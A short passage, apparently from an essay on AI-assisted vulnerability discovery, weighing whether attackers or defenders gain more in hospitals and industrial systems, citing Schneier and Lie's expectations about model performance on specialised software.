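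A hospital can update its office computers automatically, but its scanners may have to wait. It also holds valuable records and can't close for a week, which gives extortionists a strong position. Attackers will probably gain more than hospitals over the next few years, unless hospitals can isolate the equipment they can't update.

Industrial equipment is the hardest case to judge. Its flaws are often easy to find even without powerful AI, and operators may be unable to fix them, so a better tool for finding flaws offers defenders little. Schneier and Lie expect models to do worse on industrial and medical software than on the popular open-source programs that fill their training data. This slows attackers too, but an attacker who knows the equipment could supply the knowledge the model lacks. Operators also have this knowledge, and can use a model to find routes from the internet to their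 controllers, then block those routes.
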